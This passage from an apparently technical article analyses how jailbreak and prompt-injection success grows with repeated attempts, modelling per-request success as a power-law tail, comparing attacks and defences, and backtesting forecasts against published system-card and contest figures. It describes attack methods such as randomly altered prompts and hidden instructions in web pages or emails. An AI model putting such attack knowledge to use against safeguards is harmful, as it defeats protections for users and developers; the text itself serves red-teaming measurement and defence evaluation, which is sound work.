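| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 attempts |
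| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no crossing found |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no crossing supported |

The curves therefore do cross for some models, but the late loss is small. The two larger models might still fall behind after 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small model by reinforcement learning and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model near 200 attempts and stayed behind.

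### How training can help most hard problems and still lose

Yang found that training makes hard problems easier on average, despite the late loss. Among problems that the base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that remained solvable typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved on each attempt. The loss came from problems that the trained model never solved, which made up 2% to 3% of those the base model had solved.

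For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL succeeded in 105 attempts on one and none on the other. On problems like the second, the trained models usually settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Giving them up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model did not enable them to solve most of these problems.

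A spread like this lowers success at large N even if the average p stays the same. Suppose every problem in a group has p = 0.01, and training doubles p for half of them and reduces it to zero for the rest. The average is still 0.01, but success at 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* also finds the loss in problems that the base model rarely solves. When p = 0.01, a group of eight training attempts contains no correct solution 92% of the time, so training seldom has one to reinforce. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems. In a study with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary training lost.

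Training can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed to solve and found that the model came to solve some of them during training. That result alone is weak evidence, because a problem with p = 0.001 fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so rerunning the unchanged model would also solve some such problems. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, success at 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Updates on problems with more successes could lower it.

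*ProRL*, the 2025 study behind one of the models in the table, argues that longer training lets a model solve problems that the base model misses even after many attempts, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). This is compatible with the crossing Yang reports for the ProRL model, because a model can become able to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others.

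The order of training stages also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) raised success at one attempt and lowered it at 32. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model raised both. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from an idealized model of training that every gain at one attempt comes with a loss at many attempts, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the size of the loss depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

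### What changes the exponent

A change that multiplies every small p by the same factor shifts the curve sideways without changing the exponent. A judge that misses half of the successes has this effect, because it halves every p.

A change alters the exponent only if it affects hard items more than easy ones. Suppose it replaces each p with p^γ, and the share of items with p below x was proportional to x^b. The new value is below x exactly when the old p was below x^(1/γ), so the new share is proportional to x^(b/γ), and the exponent changes from b to b/γ. Yang proves this for a slightly more general case, in which items with the same old p can have different new values, as long as those values are within a constant factor of each other.

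Brown and colleagues found that the curves of models in the same family are shifted sideways from one another, which means that the models have roughly similar exponents. With the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models, halving −log(success) takes 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

The attack can change the exponent much more. Feng and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.16, 0.37 and 0.99 to three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using the same requests and judge. ADV-LLM had the smallest exponent on that model but the largest on Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.44, probably because its developers had trained it against a Llama model. An exponent measured with one attack is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist another.

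Hughes and colleagues also found that randomly altering the prompt produced steeper curves than resampling the same prompt. After 500 attempts, text attacks with altered prompts had succeeded on 24%, 56% and 68% of requests on the three models compared. These rates were 3.5 to 22 times those without alterations, which implies roughly 7%, 3% and 19% for plain resampling. For speech, the alterations multiplied the success rate by 3 on GPT-4o and by 4.75 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

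The alterations help because some versions of a request work far more often than others. Hughes and colleagues report that a prompt that had succeeded once succeeded again about 20% of the time overall, 25% for images and 15% for speech. A new version succeeds far less often on average, so a few unusually effective versions probably account for much of each request's p.

The steeper slope is weaker evidence of a thinner left tail than it may seem, because the two curves cover different success rates. With p spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, −log(success) has a slope of only 0.24 between 1 and 10 attempts, but 0.98 between 100 and 1,000. A curve that reaches only 3% can therefore look much flatter than one that reaches 56%, even if both have the same left tail. To compare the tails, a tester would have to run plain resampling until it reached similar success rates.

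Training can also thin the tail, as in Levi's linear model. In the test on grade-school mathematics, Levi trained a small language model on between 10 and 6,309 solutions written by a larger one, and the exponent rose with the number of examples before levelling off. Levi infers that a developer should put resources into training until the exponent stops rising, and into more attempts after that. Levi acknowledges that the exponent may level off at a higher value for a stronger model.

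Other results for training on worked solutions agree with this. In Yang's experiment with 4,096 attempts, the models trained this way stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Yue and colleagues found the same for a model trained on a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts, whereas a worked solution gives the model something to learn from even on a problem it would almost never solve by itself.

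### Judging a defence

A developer defending a model wants p to be close to zero for as many harmful requests as possible, which means a thick left tail in the distribution of p. A defence can lower the average p without adding much to that tail, in which case its benefit shrinks as attempts accumulate.

The table shows the effect of three hypothetical defences on a model whose values of p across requests follow the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution from the earlier example. The first divides every p by 10, the second squares every p, and the third sets p to zero for a random 30% of requests and leaves the others unchanged.

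| Attempts | Success with no defence | Every p divided by 10 | Every p squared | 30% of requests impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 73% | 26% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 91% | 72% | 71% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 91% | 84% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 69% |

Dividing every p by 10 is by far the most effective defence at one attempt but the least effective of the three at 10,000, because the attacker needs only ten times as many attempts. Squaring p halves the exponent, from 0.5 to 0.25. A request that needed 100 attempts on average now needs 10,000, and one that needed 1,000 now needs a million. Making some requests impossible is the least effective at one attempt, but it overtakes dividing by 10 after about 50 attempts and has the lowest success rate from then on.

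A single success rate cannot show which of these effects a real defence has. Hughes and colleagues broke 94% of requests on an undefended Llama model within 10,000 attempts and 52% on a Llama model with circuit breaking. If both curves had an exponent of 0.4, the defended model would need about 360 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. The difference could equally mean that nearly half the requests had become impossible. The defence probably protected some requests much more than others, because the measured order of difficulty on the defended model correlated only weakly with the order on other models. Dividing or squaring every p would have left that order unchanged.

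A request that is nearly impossible for one attack may still be easy for another. After 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had failed on 24.8% of the requests, while the random changes had failed on 7.4%. So the random changes succeeded on at least 17% of the requests where ADV-LLM failed every time. A tester who had picked ADV-LLM for its higher success rate at one attempt would have counted those requests as safe.

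## Testing a forecast and reporting it

A tester can check whether a forecasting method would have worked on a smaller scale, although confirming a forecast for 10,000 attempts requires making all 10,000. In an invented example, a tester makes 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, without stopping at the first success, and wants to forecast the success rate at 10,000. After 10 attempts at each request, 121 requests have had no successful attempt. That number falls to 64 after 100 attempts and 24 after 1,000, which is 15.1% of the set.

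### Predicting attempts already made

The first test is a backtest, in which the tester fits the method to the first 100 attempts at each request, forecasts the success rate at 1,000 attempts and compares it with the measured rate. Suppose the fitted exponent is 0.40 and 64 requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. A power law set to match that count forecasts 25.5 unbroken requests at 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 84.0%. The measured rate is 84.9%.

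The backtest covers a tenfold increase in attempts because the real forecast does too. A backtest from 500 attempts to 1,000 would be easier to pass, but passing it would be weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable.

The fit should also use the earliest attempts, in the order they were made. Feng and colleagues used random draws, which test the curve's shape fairly but would hide a change in the model or its settings partway through the run. Biroli measured the target in a separate run. The estimated difficulties of the requests correlated between the two runs at 0.85 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.96 on the larger.

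Some error is due to chance. A request with success rate p survives N attempts with probability q = (1 − p)^N, and the variance of that outcome is q(1 − q), which equals (1 − p)^N − (1 − p)^(2N). Adding this up over the test set gives

variance of the number unbroken = number of items × (failure rate at N − failure rate at 2N)

With an exponent of about 0.42, the failure rate would fall from 15.1% at 1,000 attempts to 11.3% at 2,000. The variance is then about 6, so the standard deviation is about 2.5 requests. Fitting the exponent to only 100 attempts introduces a further standard deviation of about three requests, and the two combine to roughly four. A miss of 1.5 requests is therefore well within the expected error, but a miss of ten would be a reason to doubt the forecast.

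The tester should record whether each forecast was too high or too low. Most of the forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low, which an average of absolute errors would not show.

### Other requests and another judge

Next, the tester fits the forecasting model to a random half of the requests and predicts the failure rate on the other half. Biroli did this 20 times, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The predicted failure rate for the larger Qwen model was typically off by 16%, compared with 7% when the forecasting model was fitted and tested on the same requests.

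A small test set makes this check noisy. If 24 of 159 requests are unbroken, the share of unbroken requests in two random halves differs by about 4.5 percentage points on average, before any forecasting error. The tester should repeat the split many times and report the spread.

Random halves contain the same mix of requests, so they can't show what happens when the mix changes. Biroli's second test set had six categories of harm. With Granite Guardian as judge, the typical single-attempt success rate ranged from about 2% in the hardest category to 7% in the easiest, although under stricter labels the differences could have been due to chance. Leaving out one whole category at a time would be a harder test, and closer to what happens when users ask for something the test set doesn't cover.

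The tester then has a second judge score the same outputs and refits using the new labels. When Biroli did this for 12 million outputs of the smaller Qwen model, the typical request's success rate fell from 4.6% under Granite to 0.15% under the HarmBench classifier, and to 0.05% when both judges had to agree that an output was a success. The typical request therefore needed about 30 times as many attempts under HarmBench and 90 times as many when both had to agree. Biroli's model still extrapolated well under all three sets of labels. A backtest checks whether a judge's early labels predict its later ones, so it can succeed even when most of the labels are wrong.

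This check requires a run that did not stop at the first flagged answer.

### Two tail models and the local exponent

Refitting to all 1,000 attempts in the invented run gives an exponent of 0.42. The table compares the resulting forecast with two alternatives. All three curves match the measured counts at 100 and 1,000 attempts to within one request.

| Left tail | Success at 10,000 | Requests unbroken, of 159 |
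|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.42 | 94.3% | 9.1 |
| Log-normal | 96.6% | 5.4 |
| Power law, with 5% of requests impossible | 92.1% | 12.5 |

The exponent's standard error is about 0.044, so its 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.51, and the corresponding interval for success at 10,000 attempts is 92.9% to 95.3%. Both alternative forecasts fall outside the second interval. That interval assumes the power law holds and covers only the uncertainty in its exponent, so more data would narrow it even if the law were wrong.

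Feng and colleagues' results show the same problem in real data. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, under the judge that gave the largest error, the five repeated forecasts had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, but their average was 6.1 points below the true rate. In six of the twelve combinations, the average forecast was off from the true rate by more than twice the standard deviation.

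Biroli resampled the requests with replacement and refitted 200 times for each model. This adds the uncertainty from the choice of requests to the interval, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tail model. The simplest remedy is to report forecasts from at least two tail models next to the interval.

A backtest can help to choose between the power law and the log-normal. A log-normal curve through the counts at 10 and 100 attempts forecasts about 17 unbroken requests at 1,000 attempts, while the power law forecasts 25.5. The measured count is 24, which favours the power law. But the uncertainty is about four requests, so a miss of seven does not rule out the log-normal.

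Finally, the tester plots the local exponent of the failure rate. In the example, it is 0.28 between 10 and 100 attempts and 0.43 between 100 and 1,000. Both models predict a rise at this stage, but between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts the power law predicts an exponent of 0.42 and the log-normal predicts 0.65. The plot should end where a single request accounts for more than half of the failure rate.

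### How the number of items limits the forecast

With 159 items, each unsolved item adds 0.63 percentage points to the measured failure rate, so that rate cannot fall between zero and 0.63%. A fitted curve can still give a value such as 0.2%, but this corresponds to about a third of one item, and no count on this test set could confirm it.

If all 159 requests eventually succeed, the failure rate on new requests of the same kind could be as high as 1.9%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

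Feng and colleagues tested the effect of smaller sets on SABER, their anchored forecasting method. Its mean error rose from 1.7 percentage points with 159 items to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. The smaller sets came from the same 159 requests that apparently also supplied the true rate, so the 1.7-point error leaves out any error from the choice of requests. As calculated earlier, that choice alone produces an error of about 2.4 points when 10% of items remain unsolved.

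They also varied how they divided a fixed number of attempts among items. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 items, 2.19 for 80 and 2.15 for 159. With about 800 attempts, the corresponding errors were 3.46, 2.98 and 3.42. The paper prints both totals ten times too large. On a set of this size, the division hardly matters as long as each item gets more than a few attempts.

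When there are plenty of items, their formula favours spreading the attempts over many of them. For a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and 10,000 attempts in total, it gives the most precise exponent with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 items. But this assumes that the Beta distribution is right, and the design is one of the worst for testing the tail model, because ten attempts at an item cannot distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.0001. A tester who wants both a precise exponent and a test of the tail could make 10 attempts at every item and several thousand at a random subset.

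### From the test set to real use

A forecast that passes every check still applies only to similar items, the same attack procedure and a limited range of N.

The data available for testing limit the range of N. Kazdan and colleagues had 10,000 samples per item, so they could not resolve values of p below 10^(−4), and they call this a hard limit on testing the accuracy of their forecasts. A forecast for a million attempts depends mostly on items with p below that value.

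The method does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that tests with fixed goals and non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security. In the public contest that Zou describes, people attacked 50 AI agents and produced about one policy violation in every 25 chats. Willison (2026) similarly points out that 6,000 failed attempts to trick a model with hidden instructions do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. If those attempts were independent and alike, they would put the average success rate below about 0.05%, but only for that kind of attack.

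Limits on repeated queries have the opposite effect. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated refusals may keep the real number of attempts far below N. People who run an open model on their own computers face no such limit.

The chance of at least one success also depends on whether the N attempts go to one item or to many. Feng and colleagues treat the two cases separately. If each attempt targets a new, randomly chosen harmful request, the single-item formula applies with the average p, and the chance approaches 100% exponentially. If all N attempts target one randomly chosen request, the chance follows the slower power law.

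For the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distribution has an average p of 14.7%. Twenty attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer if each uses a different request, but a 60% chance if they all use the same one. The expected number of harmful answers is 2.9 either way. A provider that wants to know how many harmful answers its users will get therefore needs the average p and the number of harmful requests. The success rate at N is the chance that someone who tries one request N times gets at least one harmful answer.

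A forecast must first exclude harmless traffic from the count of attempts. If only one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain about 100 attacks. Feng and colleagues show that when the attacks all target one request, the power law still holds at large N, with N replaced by the expected number of attacks.

### What developers publish

Most published figures for several attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. According to VentureBeat's comparison of spring 2026 documents, Anthropic reported success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta did not show how success grew with more attempts.

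The figures in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 results, VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6, and TechFeed reports those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Mythos Preview figures are from *Section 8* of an online summary of its card.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts |
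|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, indirect prompt injection | about 0.1% | 4.8% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

Three points on one curve are enough for a rough backtest. For Opus 4.5, the empirical law drawn through the rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts 67.8% at 100, which is about five percentage points too high. Extending the line through the rates at 10 and 100 attempts gives 82% at 1,000, but a reader cannot calculate an interval for that forecast without knowing the number of items.

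Measurements at two numbers of attempts can show that p varies between items. After 200 attempts, Opus 4.6 had still not failed on 21.4% of the computer-use scenarios. If every scenario had p = 17.8%, it would have failed on practically all of them within 50 attempts, so p must be far lower for some scenarios than for others. With safeguards, it failed on 57.1% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

At very low success rates, even this inference fails. If all items had p = 0.2%, 15 attempts would succeed on 3.0% of them, whereas Opus 5's rate was 2.0%. The 0.2% is rounded, so rounding could account for most of the gap. The curve is still close to N times the average p, so it gives almost no information about the left tail.

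The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The 2.0% must be an average over attacks or over estimated probabilities, because counting scenarios in which an attack succeeded would give 3.6% for even one success. A reader needs to know which average it is before comparing it with the attack success rate of Hughes and colleagues. The benchmark also replaced one that Claude models had nearly saturated, so the results for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 are not on the same scale.

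The number of environments in a browser test limits how small a failure rate it can measure. Mythos Preview failed in 1 of 148 environments, or 0.68%, which is the smallest rate above zero that a test of that size can show. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%.

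OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for indirect attacks on the Sol version and notes that this is not the probability of a breach in actual use. With that average, the success rate at 100 attempts could be anything from 3.77%, if a few items always succeed and the rest never do, to 97.9%, if every item has the same chance of success on each attempt.

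Dziemian (2026) describes a contest that the security firm Gray Swan designed with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The published success rates are again shares of all attempts. People in a contest can learn from failures and choose their targets, so these rates cannot be used as p in the formulas for independent attempts.

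### A sample report

For the invented run, a report could read as follows. The results for the second judge and for the split halves are invented too.

> The testers made n = 1,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, randomly changing the prompt each time and continuing after the first success. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, 84.9% of the requests succeeded at least once. A beta-binomial fit with a power-law tail (exponent 0.42) forecasts 94.3% at N = 10,000, with a 95% interval of 92.9% to 95.3% if the power law holds. A log-normal tail gives 96.6%, and a tail with 5% impossible requests gives 92.1%. When fitted to the first 100 attempts, the power law forecast 84.0% at 1,000, 0.9 points too low. Fits to half of the requests missed the rate on the other half by about four points on average. With a stricter second judge, the forecast falls to 88%. The forecast applies to independent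 attempts at these requests, up to 10,000 each. It does not cover other kinds of request or attackers who adapt.
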